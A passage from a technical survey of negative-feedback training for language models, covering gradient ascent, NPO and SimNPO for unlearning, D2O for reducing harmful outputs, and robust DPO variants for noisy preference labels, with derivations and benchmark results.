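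*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) analyses how updates change both parameters and logits. It attributes squeezing to the directions in which the loss curves most steeply, because negative updates make the gap between predictions and targets grow fastest there. It proposes using an existing training method that penalises this curvature without changing the DPO loss or the source of the answers.

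## Gradient ascent on bad answers and its bounded replacement

The simplest way to train on answers labelled bad is gradient ascent (GA), which raises the model's prediction loss on them, whereas ordinary training lowers it. GA is common in machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on certain texts. Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to have their data deleted, and retraining a large model without those data usually costs too much. GA often ruins the model, so several later objectives try to make the unwanted text less likely while limiting the damage.

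### Why gradient ascent does not stop

Written as a loss to minimise, GA is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in \mathcal{D}_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}_f$ is the forget set, the collection of answers to remove. This loss has no lower bound, so no setting of the parameters minimises it.

Under GA, the push also gets stronger as the bad token becomes less likely, which makes matters worse. The push scales with $1-p(y)$, which shrinks in ordinary training as the model learns the correct token but grows towards 1 under GA. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a linear classifier, in which the gradient on an example the model has already unlearned is roughly the input vector and does not shrink as training goes on.

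The parameters therefore keep moving at a steady speed after there is nothing left to remove. Because all answers depend on the same parameters, the rest of the model's behaviour changes too. Zhang and colleagues call this catastrophic collapse. A lower learning rate delays it. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes GA's sensitivity to the learning rate as well documented.

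Unlikelihood training, a 2019 method for reducing repetition in generated text, already had a bounded loss. It minimises $-\log(1-p(y))$ for each unwanted token, which cannot fall below zero. Each step lowers the token's logit by $\eta\,p(y)$. For a token with a probability of 0.01, that is about a hundred times less than under GA, so the method barely changes tokens that are already unlikely.

### Deriving NPO from DPO

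Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) bounds the loss by a different route. A forget set contains only bad answers, so Zhang and colleagues delete the preferred answer's term from the DPO loss, which amounts to fixing its implicit reward at zero. With $r = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, the ratio of the current to the reference probability of the bad answer, the result is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_f}\big[\log \sigma(-\beta \log r)\big] = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_f}\big[\log(1 + r^\beta)\big]$$

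Since $r^\beta$ is positive, the loss never falls below zero. Its gradient is GA's gradient times a weight for each answer:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_f}\big[W\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big], \qquad W = \frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}$$

At the start of training, the model and its reference assign the answer the same probability, so $r = 1$, $W = 1$, and the first step is exactly a GA step. Without the factor of 2 in the loss, which is there for this reason, $W$ would start at one half. As the answer becomes less likely, $r$ and $W$ fall towards zero. With $\beta = 0.1$, $W$ is 0.54 after the answer's log-probability has fallen by 10, 0.24 after a fall of 20, and 0.013 after a fall of 50.

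A smaller $\beta$ makes the weight fade later. For any fixed $r$, $r^\beta$ approaches 1 as $\beta$ goes to 0, so $W$ approaches 1 and NPO becomes GA. The losses also match up to a constant in this limit. When $\beta$ is small, $\log(1+r^\beta)$ is close to $\log 2 + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\log r$. Multiplying by $2/\beta$ gives $\log r$ plus a constant, and $\log r$ differs from the GA loss only by a constant.

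NPO starts with $W = 1$ even for answers that were already improbable before training, whereas unlikelihood training does not. The squeezing effect can therefore occur under NPO as it does under GA, at least until $W$ shrinks.

### Linear and logarithmic divergence

Suppose that GA lowers the log-probability of a bad answer by one per unit of time. Let $u$ be the total fall. Then

$$\text{GA:}\quad \frac{du}{dt} = 1 \qquad\qquad \text{NPO:}\quad \frac{du}{dt} = \frac{2}{1+e^{\beta u}}$$

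because $r = e^{-u}$. The second equation has the solution $u + (e^{\beta u}-1)/\beta = 2t$. The table uses $\beta = 0.1$, the value that *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) sets for NPO in its comparison of eight unlearning methods.

| Time | Fall in log-probability under GA | Under NPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 7.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 53 |
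| 10,000 | 10,000 | 76 |

The falls in an answer's log-probability under gradient ascent and NPO are close at first. Later, each tenfold increase in time adds only about 23 to the fall under NPO, but a fall of 53 already makes an answer about $10^{23}$ times less likely. The fall never stops, because the gradient is not zero at any finite log-probability. The NPO loss has a floor, but the model approaches it only as the answer's probability approaches zero, so NPO also diverges, though far more slowly than gradient ascent.

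Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression with two labels. The forget set has $n$ examples $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and the model predicts label 1 with probability $\sigma(\langle x, \theta\rangle)$. The theorem assumes that there are no more examples than parameters, that the examples are linearly independent, and that their lengths and the starting parameters lie within fixed bounds. The examples must also be nearly orthogonal, with $|\langle x_i, x_j\rangle| \le C_0/n$ for every pair. Let $D_t$ be the total change in the model's logits on the forget set after $t$ steps, measured as the length of the vector of changes. For constants that do not depend on $t$ or $n$,

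$$\text{GA:}\quad C_1\frac{\eta t}{\sqrt n} \le D_t \le C_2\frac{\eta t}{\sqrt n}$$

$$\text{NPO:}\quad \frac{\sqrt n}{\beta}\log\Big(1 + C_3\frac{\eta t}{n}\Big) \le D_t \le \frac{\sqrt n}{\beta}\log\Big(1 + C_4\frac{\eta t}{n}\Big)$$

where the result for NPO also requires $\eta \le 1$.

The proof relies mainly on near-orthogonality, which ensures that the push from an example on its own logit is at least twice the combined effect of all the other examples. Under GA, each logit then moves by at least a fixed amount at every step. Under NPO, the weight shrinks exponentially as the logit moves, so the logit's total movement grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

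The same assumption limits how well the theorem applies to language models. Answers to similar questions share words and sentence patterns, so their gradients overlap, which spreads damage from the forget set to everything else. The theorem also measures movement on the forget set only. And with two labels, probability taken from one can only go to the other, so squeezing cannot arise. Zhang and colleagues partly address these limits with a simulation of 200 points to forget and 1,000 to keep, in which they tuned the learning rate for each method. On the points to keep, models trained with GA drifted ever further from a model retrained without the forget set, even with an added loss on those points. With NPO and the same added loss, the drift levelled off.

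### Forgetting fictitious authors

The main experiments use TOFU, a benchmark with 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on the full set, then tried to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because the authors are invented, the model can't have learned about them in pretraining, so a model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors serves as the reference for perfect forgetting.

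The benchmark has two main scores. Model utility combines performance on the remaining authors, real authors and general facts. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares how the unlearned and retrained models behave on the forgotten questions. Zhang and colleagues count any value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting, but a high p-value means only that the test found no clear difference. The threshold is easier to pass on the 1% task, which has only 40 questions, than on the larger tasks.

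When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, GA reached its best forget quality at the sixth gradient step and then deteriorated sharply. It also peaked and crashed on the larger sets, where its forget quality never reached 0.05. GA is usable only with early stopping, but the best stopping point varied between tasks with no recognisable pattern. NPO's forget quality rose over several epochs and then stayed level. The runs were short, with ten epochs on the 5% set taking about 60 steps. The learning rate also declined for most of each run, which helps any method level off, though GA crashed under the same schedule.

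Only the NPO variants exceeded a forget quality of 0.05 on the 5% task. On the 10% task, only NPO combined with a retain loss, the ordinary prediction loss on the remaining authors, achieved meaningful forgetting while preserving most of the model's utility. The plotted results are averages over five seeds, taken at the epoch where each method's forget quality peaked, so they exclude GA's later crash.

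When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 on the 10% task, utility improved, as expected, but so did forget quality. They conjecture that the retain loss preserves sentence patterns while NPO removes the facts, so the model answers with a fluent sentence about the wrong person or place, much as a retrained model would. Raising the weight from 2 to 5 increased utility but made forgetting worse. Adding the same loss to GA did not prevent the collapse in forget quality.

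NPO with an equally weighted retain loss was the only method to exceed 0.05 when forgetting 20% and 30% of the authors, but it reached only about 0.001 at 50%. Raising the weight of the retain loss to 5 brought it above 0.05 at 50% and kept utility above 0.55. A weight of 12 gave the same result at 90%. At that weight, the "negative" objective depends heavily on positive examples, so its success is weak evidence of how NPO behaves alone.

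Deleting DPO's preferred term can help when no good preferred answer is available, because a poor substitute can teach the model an unwanted habit. Zhang and colleagues trained models using DPO with "I don't know" as the preferred response to each question the model was meant to forget. The resulting models tended to profess ignorance of common knowledge too.

### The case against the reference model

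Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), including three of NPO's four authors, argue in *Simplicity Prevails* that NPO measures forgetting in the wrong way. NPO compares each answer's probability with its probability under the reference model, which has memorised some answers much better than others. The same relative fall can leave a well-memorised answer recognisable while pushing a half-memorised one far below the probability a retrained model would give it. They call this reference-model bias.

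To test for it, they fine-tuned a model on only half of a 5% forget set and then unlearned both halves. NPO scored a forget quality of 0.00 on the half the model had memorised and 0.47 on the half it had never seen. They attribute this to NPO giving memorised answers a smaller weight because their reference probability is high. This cannot hold at the start of unlearning, when $r = 1$ and $W = 1$ for every answer, as they note in their second objection. The simpler reading is that NPO pushes all answers equally at first, although memorised ones need a stronger push.

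Their second objection is that a weight close to 1 makes early NPO nearly identical to GA, so much of the damage can occur before the weight fades. In their runs NPO lost more utility in the first epochs than the alternative they propose, SimNPO. It drops the reference model and divides the log-probability by the answer's length in tokens, $|y|$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_f}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \gamma\Big)\Big]$$

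The margin $\gamma$ is normally 0. Writing $\bar p = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$ for the typical probability per token, the weight on GA's gradient becomes

$$W' = \frac{1}{|y|}\cdot\frac{2\bar p^{\,\beta}}{1+\bar p^{\,\beta}}$$

With $\beta = 2.5$, and leaving out the factor $1/|y|$, an answer with $\bar p = 0.99$ gets a weight of 0.99 and one with $\bar p = 0.5$ gets 0.30. SimNPO therefore gives the most weight to the best-memorised answers from the first step. In the experiment with the two halves, SimNPO scored 0.70 on both.

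The factor $1/|y|$ is a separate change. The log-probability of a long answer is a sum over many tokens, so its gradient is large. A rough calculation by Fan and colleagues suggests that the number of steps NPO needs to unlearn an answer is proportional to $1/|y|$, whereas the number SimNPO needs does not depend on length. NPO forgot longer answers better, with a forget quality of 0.81 on the longer half of a set and 0.58 on the shorter half. As $\beta$ goes to 0, SimNPO becomes GA with each answer weighted by $1/|y|$, a limit that *TULIP* (2026) also gives. When Fan and colleagues combined this limiting case with a retain loss, it already forgot much better than the unweighted version. Some of SimNPO's advantage therefore comes from correcting for length, independently of the reference model.

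The table shows results from Fan and colleagues. GradDiff (gradient difference) is GA with a retain loss, and NPO and SimNPO also use a retain loss. The last column gives the score for knowledge the model should keep on MUSE Books, a benchmark for removing the text of the Harry Potter novels. The original model scored 67.0 on this measure and 0.62 on TOFU utility.

| Method | TOFU 5%: forget quality | TOFU 5%: utility | TOFU 10%: forget quality | TOFU 10%: utility | MUSE Books: knowledge kept |
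|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | below 0.001 | 0.00 | below 0.001 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| GradDiff | below 0.001 | 0.56 | below 0.001 | 0.54 | 0.1 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 23.7 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 48.3 |

On TOFU, the retain loss lets GA keep most of the model's utility, and the bounded loss mainly improves forget quality. On the novels, NPO avoided GA's total collapse but still lost almost two thirds of the knowledge the model should have kept.

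*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) argues that because SimNPO has no reference model, nothing controls how far the trained model drifts from its starting point. It reports that utility falls steeply under SimNPO, even with a retain loss. The criticism partly applies to NPO too, because its reference model determines when the downward push on an answer's probability fades but does not pull the model back towards its starting point.

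### Which loss comes out ahead

Independent comparisons mostly agree that plain GA is the worst choice, but they disagree on how good NPO is. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala et al., 2025) gave each of eight methods 27 tuning trials on TOFU and scored them on forgetting, privacy and utility. The privacy score is high when attacks that try to tell whether a text was in the training data give similar results on the unlearned model and the retrained one.

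| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the forgotten authors | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |

NPO kept nearly all its utility but forgot more than the retrained model does. Its loss has no stopping point, and the resulting excessive forgetting ruins the privacy score, because an implausibly unlikely answer is a sign that someone removed it. The tuning may have added to the problem, since Dorna and colleagues selected settings by forgetting and utility alone. They did not use the privacy score, which requires a retrained model that developers normally do not have.

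The overall score is a harmonic mean, which falls close to zero whenever one component does. A plain average of the same three numbers would give SimNPO 0.65, GradDiff (GA with a retain loss) 0.59 and NPO 0.52, putting GradDiff ahead of NPO. Dorna and colleagues warn that different ranking schemes can produce very different orders. SimNPO leads under both averages, and its perfect utility score suggests that enough tuning can avoid the damage reported in *Unlearning That Lasts*.

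Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) judge NPO more harshly in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*. In their run on the 5% task, NPO reduced the model's utility from 0.76 to 0.11. They blame penalising every token of a bad answer, including ordinary words that good answers also need. When they applied NPO only to words that GPT-4 had marked as sensitive, utility still fell by 74%. They then replaced the log-probability in the loss with the logits of the sensitive words and added an ordinary prediction loss on the remaining words, and the model kept most of its utility. The switch to logits fits the analysis of squeezing, because pushing down one logit does not raise the logits of likely alternatives, except through shared parameters.

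Liu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, likewise found that GA could make models that process images and text forget thoroughly, but with a large loss of utility, and that NPO was steadier. Their reference model was trained only on data to be kept, so a memorised answer starts with $r$ above 1 and $W$ between 1 and 2, and their version of NPO begins with a stronger push than GA.

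*Replay What Matters* (2026) describes two repairs to gradient ascent that supply a replacement for the bad answer. FLAT contrasts the bad answer with a safe template such as a refusal, and Smooth Gradient Ascent trains at the same time on normal text the model generated.

### From unlearning to alignment

These experiments isolate the effect of the loss unusually well because GA and NPO used the same model, bad answers and number of epochs. The weight $W$ must therefore explain why GA crashed and NPO plateaued. It should make a similar difference in any training that lowers the probability of a fixed set of answers over many steps.

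The conditions of an unlearning benchmark nevertheless favour negative training. The TOFU model was first fine-tuned on the answers it later had to forget, and in the experiments of Fan and colleagues it assigned them a length-adjusted probability of about 0.99 before unlearning. Rejected answers in alignment data may instead be improbable from the start, and squeezing is worst for improbable answers. Stable unlearning on TOFU is therefore no evidence that NPO would be stable on such data.

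Unlearning and alignment also define success differently. On TOFU, a fluent falsehood about an invented author is close to ideal, because a model retrained without that author's data would produce one too, but an aligned model should not answer a medical question with a fluent falsehood. NPO lowers the probability of one answer, and what replaces it depends on which other answers the model already assigns high probability. The forgetting may also be shallow. Dorna and colleagues cite work in which paraphrasing the questions raised the scores of supposedly unlearned models tenfold.

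WMDP, which measures hazardous knowledge, is the closest test to a safety application. Fan and colleagues used NPO and SimNPO to remove biosecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B, an open chat model. Both methods reduced its accuracy on the hazardous questions from 65% to 26%, but its MMLU score fell from 59% to 44% with NPO and to 48% with SimNPO. RMU, which alters the model's internal representations in three layers, reduced accuracy on the hazardous questions only to 32% but kept MMLU at 57%. Fan and colleagues conclude that any method that works by driving the model away from its starting point will lose some utility.

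## Human-labelled bad answers contrasted with the model's own samples

NPO does not control what replaces a bad answer. Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D2O) addresses this with answers sampled from the model itself. Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) report in *Negating Negatives* that D2O reduces harmful output much more than DPO does, with "better training stability and faster convergence". Their ablations, which removed one part of the method at a time, suggest that much of the improvement comes from how they generated the samples.

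### The case against preferred answers

Duan and colleagues first examine the quality of preference data. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of about 300,000 pairs of answers labelled for safety, 47% of pairs contain two unsafe answers, and only 37% have a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one. GPT-4 chose the preferred answer in 48% of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs and 34% of Anthropic-HH pairs, though these figures don't show how many of the other comparisons were ties.

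A toxicity classifier flagged 34% of the preferred answers in one of these datasets and 8% in the other, but the paper is inconsistent about which is which. The 34% figure is probably for PKU-SafeRLHF. The classifier flagged 41% of all answers there and 47% of the bad ones, which would be hard to reconcile with a rate of 8% among the preferred answers.

Duan and colleagues call a preferred answer noisy if it is toxic or if it is more harmful than the rejected one. These are different faults. If the preferred answer is the more harmful one, the label is wrong and reverses the DPO gradient, so the worse answer gains probability. If both answers are harmful, the label can be correct, but DPO will still make a harmful answer more likely.

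How much damage a pair of harmful answers does depends on the rest of the data. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that if the preferred and rejected answers are independent draws from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

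DPO does not boost a harmful answer that is equally common among the preferred and rejected answers. With $\beta = 0.1$, it reduces the probability of a harmful answer that is twice as common among the rejected answers by a factor of about 1,000. But most answers appear only once in real datasets, so DPO can still learn to imitate a harmful answer if it is among the preferred ones.

The labels on the bad answers may also be noisy. The classifier flagged fewer than half of the answers that annotators had marked unsafe, so either it misses much of the harm or many of the labels are wrong. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyse noise in the negative samples.

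### The loss and the samples

For each prompt, D2O uses one bad answer $y_l$ and $K$ sampled answers $y_1, \dots, y_K$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{D2O}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{r^-}(y_i \mid x)} - \alpha \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{r^+}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The first term is the average implicit reward of the samples, and the second is the implicit reward of the bad answer, with its own coefficient $\alpha$. If $K = 1$, $\alpha = \beta$ and the two reference models are the same, this is the DPO loss with a sampled answer in place of the preferred one.

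In the design, $\pi_{r^-}$ is a more harmful model, such as the one before alignment, and $\pi_{r^+}$ is a more helpful one, such as the model from the latest round of training. The main experiments used the original model for both, so they do not test the use of two different references.

The experiments used $K = 11$ and $\alpha = \beta = 0.1$. Duan and colleagues generated most of the samples before training, 11 for each of 14,016 prompts. They placed one of 11 "moral instructions" before each prompt, for example a request to avoid anything dangerous, illegal, racist or sexist. They left these instructions out during training and testing, so the model learned to answer a plain prompt as if the instruction were attached. After 200 training steps, they began to replace some samples with new ones from the current model, at longer and longer intervals.

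### What averaging does to gradient noise

The gradient of the D2O loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[w\left(\frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\right)\right]$$

where $w$ is the same kind of weight as in DPO and fades as the gap between samples and bad answer widens. The upward push is now an average. Suppose that each sample's gradient has variance $s^2$ and that the correlation between any two of them is $\rho$. The variance of the average is then

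$$s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right)$$

| Correlation $\rho$ | Variance left with 11 samples | Equivalent number of independent samples | Variance left with unlimited samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 11 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 5.5 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 36% | 2.8 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 1.8 | 50% |

Answers to the same prompt are correlated because they share its topic and much of its wording. Averaging out the differences between prompts therefore requires more prompts per batch, not more samples per prompt. Duan and colleagues did not measure the correlation $\rho$, but they report Self-BLEU, a measure of how much the texts in a collection overlap, of 30.4 for the D2O data and 21.2 for the human-labelled pairs, so the samples repeat one another more than the human data do.

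There is also only one bad answer per prompt, so averaging over the model's samples doesn't reduce the noise from that answer's gradient. Before applying the weight and coefficients, if all the gradients were independent with equal variance $s^2$ and $\alpha = \beta$, replacing one preferred answer with $K$ samples would reduce the total variance from $2s^2$ to $s^2(1 + 1/K)$, which is at best half.

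Averaging inside $\sigma$ also gives all $K$ samples the same weight. Suppose the bad answer and ten samples have an implicit reward of 0, and an eleventh sample, which is harmful, has −4. If DPO treated these as 11 separate pairs, the harmful sample would get a weight of 0.98 and the others 0.50. D2O gives every sample a weight of 0.59. An unusual sample therefore has less influence in D2O, which supports Duan and colleagues' claim that the average smooths out occasional harmful samples. But averaging removes only random variation, so the average will still be harmful if most of the samples are.

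### The bound and the two-way restraint

Duan and colleagues describe D2O as learning a Bradley-Terry preference between two distributions, the model's answers and the bad answers, instead of between two individual answers. The resulting preference probability can be lower than the average probability over individual pairs, although they state that it never is. For example, if two pairs have reward gaps of −4 and 0, the probability computed from the average gap is 0.12, while the average of the two probabilities is 0.26.

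A similar bound does hold for the losses. Because $-\log\sigma$ is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that the D2O loss is never higher than the average DPO loss over the same $K$ pairs, if $\alpha = \beta$ and the reference models match. This holds for any model, so a D2O loss lower than the DPO loss is not evidence that the model is better.

The paper's other main theoretical claim is that D2O's loss implicitly restrains the model with the Jeffreys divergence, which is the sum of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$. The first term penalises giving answers that the reference model would rarely give, and the second penalises abandoning answers that it often gives. The proof derives the bad answer's reward from an objective with $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$ and assumes that the solution has the same logarithmic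 form as in DPO. The proof fails at this step because the actual solution is $r(y) = \lambda - \alpha\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi^*(y)$ for some constant $\lambda$, which has no logarithm.

It is easier to see what the samples do by looking at the loss directly. If they come from the reference model without any instruction, their average log-ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

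This starts at its maximum of zero, so the samples can only hold the model in place. With the moral instructions, the samples come from a different distribution $q$, and the average becomes

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

which grows as the model approaches $q$. The instructions thus turn the samples from a restraint into a target.

Samples from the current model would do neither. For a fixed weight $w$, the updates that raise their likelihood cancel on average, just as equal penalties on on-policy samples do. Unfiltered samples restrain the model only if they come from an earlier version of it.

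### The experiment on Alpaca-7B

The main experiment started from Alpaca-7B, an early model trained to follow instructions. Two reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF labels scored the answers, one for harmfulness (lower is better) and one for helpfulness (higher is better). The scores have no fixed range. The harmfulness model matches human labels about 70% of the time. The table also includes the ablations.

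| Training | Answers pushed up | Harmfulness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Alpaca-7B) | – | 1.36 | −11.86 |
| Gradient ascent (GA) | TruthfulQA answers | 1.21 | −12.01 |
| D2O without samples | none | −0.91 | −13.49 |
| SFT on the samples, no bad answers | instructed samples | −1.44 | −13.53 |
| DPO, one human pair per prompt | human-preferred | −1.02 | −13.39 |
| DPO, all 297,000 human pairs | human-preferred | −3.16 | −13.28 |
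| DPO on D2O's data | instructed samples | −2.97 | −11.88 |
| D2O without moral instructions | plain samples | 1.09 | −12.45 |
| D2O | instructed samples | −4.27 | −13.17 |

D2O had the lowest harmfulness in this comparison, and its MMLU score stayed at about 38.6, the same as the original model's. GPT-4, prompted to prioritise harmlessness, preferred D2O's answers to Alpaca's in 62% of comparisons, compared with 32% for DPO trained on the small human dataset and 40% for DPO trained on the full one. Two students who rated answers to 200 prompts without knowing their source also found D2O the least harmful, and about as helpful as DPO trained on the full dataset.

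D2O also lowered helpfulness from −11.86 to −13.17. Some of this drop may be unavoidable, since a refusal to help with a theft can score as unhelpful. But DPO on the same data kept helpfulness at −11.88 while reaching a harmfulness of −2.97. Compared with DPO, D2O's averaged loss did 1.30 better on harmfulness and 1.29 worse on helpfulness.

GA is a weak baseline here. Its scores for harmfulness, helpfulness and MMLU are all close to the original model's, so the run seems to have barely changed the model, although Duan and colleagues say it shows catastrophic unlearning. This version of GA also trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, to counteract unlearning.

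### Which part of the method did the work

Without the model's own samples, D2O reduces to the NPO loss up to a constant factor, and training on the human-labelled bad answers alone lowers harmfulness from 1.36 to −0.91. DPO, which pairs the same bad answers with human-preferred ones, reaches −1.02, so the human-preferred answers added almost nothing in this dataset, as Duan and colleagues argue.

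They also claim that human labels for bad answers matter more than those for good ones, partly because DPO reached only −0.73 on pairs ranked by GPT-3.5, compared with −2.97 on D2O's data. That comparison can't isolate the effect of the bad answers, because the preferred answers also differ and D2O's data contain 168,000 responses, compared with 28,000 in the GPT-3.5-ranked data.

The moral instructions matter most. Without them, harmfulness was 1.09, worse than with no samples. The analysis of the loss suggests that the plain samples held the model near its harmful starting point. They did preserve more helpfulness. SFT on the instructed samples, without any bad answers, reached a harmfulness of −1.44, but MMLU dropped to 27. That run used a learning rate 100 times higher than D2O's, which may explain the drop.

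Results on two other models support the same interpretation. On Qwen2-1.5B, SFT on the samples reduced harmfulness from 5.61 to −0.71, while D2O reduced it to −3.81, so SFT achieved about two thirds of D2O's improvement. On Phi-3-mini, which had already been trained with DPO, SFT on the samples scored better than D2O on both harmfulness (−15.50 against −15.13) and helpfulness (−0.80 against −2.16).

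D2O does not learn from dispreferred samples alone, as Cheng describes it, because the instructions are human guidance about what a good answer looks like, even if nobody labels the individual answers.

Averaging accounts for the remaining gap, from −2.97 for DPO on D2O's data to −4.27 for D2O. Duan and colleagues also tested a variant that averages the $K$ losses instead of the rewards, and report −3.39. The harmfulness, helpfulness and general reward figures for this variant are identical to those printed for an unrelated variant with moving reference models, so one set is probably a copying error. They also varied $K$. Even $K = 1$ gave lower harmfulness than DPO on the small human dataset, though with poor helpfulness, and results were best at $K = 9$. A larger $K$ also adds data, so this test does not isolate the effect of averaging either.

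Refreshing the samples during training made little difference to D2O. Harmfulness was −4.27 with refreshing and −4.21 without it. D2O's success is therefore mostly evidence that off-policy training works on answers generated in advance.

### Is it more stable and faster?

Harmfulness fell by 4.9 points in the first quarter of D2O training, about five times as much as with DPO on the small human dataset. This is the best evidence for faster convergence because it measures the answers rather than the loss. With batches of 32 prompts, the D2O run took about 440 steps, so the first quarter ended around step 110, before the first new samples arrived at step 200.

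D2O ran for one pass over the prompts and DPO for three, so D2O took a third as many steps. But each D2O step processed 12 answers per prompt instead of two, and over the full run it processed about 168,000 answers to DPO's 84,000. D2O also required generating 154,000 samples, which Duan and colleagues list as a limitation. D2O was faster per step and per human label, but it is unclear whether it was also faster in total computing time, or how much of the speed came from the better samples. A plot of harmfulness over time for DPO trained on D2O's data would have helped to show how much the samples contributed.

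The evidence for stability is weaker. It consists of two training-loss curves, of which D2O's is smoother and falls faster. The other curve is for DPO on the small human dataset according to the text, but on the full data according to the caption. Either way, the curves show different objectives. Averaging 11 rewards before computing the loss smooths the curve even if the model trains no more steadily.

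Duan and colleagues don't report the spread across random seeds, but it can be roughly gauged from a variant in which they updated one reference model every 100 steps as a moving average with a coefficient of 0.992. If that coefficient is the weight on the old reference, as is usual, four updates would move the reference only about 3% of the way towards the trained model. The run should then have been almost identical to standard D2O, but it scored −3.90 instead of −4.27 on harmfulness and −12.43 instead of −13.17 on helpfulness, so gaps of that size may be due to chance.

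D2O is also sensitive to its coefficients. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.10 to 0.05 changed harmfulness from −4.27 to −6.22, and setting both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0.15 gave −2.25. These changes are larger than D2O's lead over DPO on the full data. No independent group appears to have published a replication.

### Correcting the labels instead

Much of the later work on noisy preferences keeps both answers and changes how DPO treats the label. Robust DPO assumes that a known share $\varepsilon$ of labels is reversed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its loss as

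$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_l, y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

On average, this equals the DPO loss on correct labels, so the correction removes the bias. But the subtracted term has no upper limit, so the corrected loss has no lower limit, just as with GA. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the weight on a pair falls from 0.83 towards 0.33 as the gap between the rewards grows, so training keeps pushing the rewards apart. In ordinary DPO, the weight falls from 0.50 towards zero.

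Conservative DPO (cDPO) adds the reversed loss instead of subtracting it, which amounts to replacing each label with a probability. It is biased towards caution but has a natural stopping point, because its loss is lowest at a finite gap, $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, or about 1.4 for $\varepsilon = 0.2$. *PORT* (2026) describes two other approaches, filtering out suspect pairs and giving them less weight.

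Both formulas use a single noise rate for all pairs, which doesn't fit data where the noise follows a pattern. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reversed labels according to the length of the answers and found that Dr.DPO, a reweighting method, did worse than plain DPO once 20% or more of the labels were wrong. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates whether each pair's label is correct, reversed or effectively a tie, and then reinforces, reverses or neutralises the pair. A tie suits two equally harmful answers, which a single rate of reversed labels can't represent. However, the estimate relies on the model's own implicit rewards, so a confident but mistaken model could reverse a correct label.

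Robust methods can also perform worse than plain DPO when the labels are clean. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compared plain DPO with its proposed robust method on a public-health planning task. With clean labels, plain DPO scored 55.0 and the robust method scored 35.3. With moderate noise, plain DPO scored 45.0 and the robust method scored 63.9.

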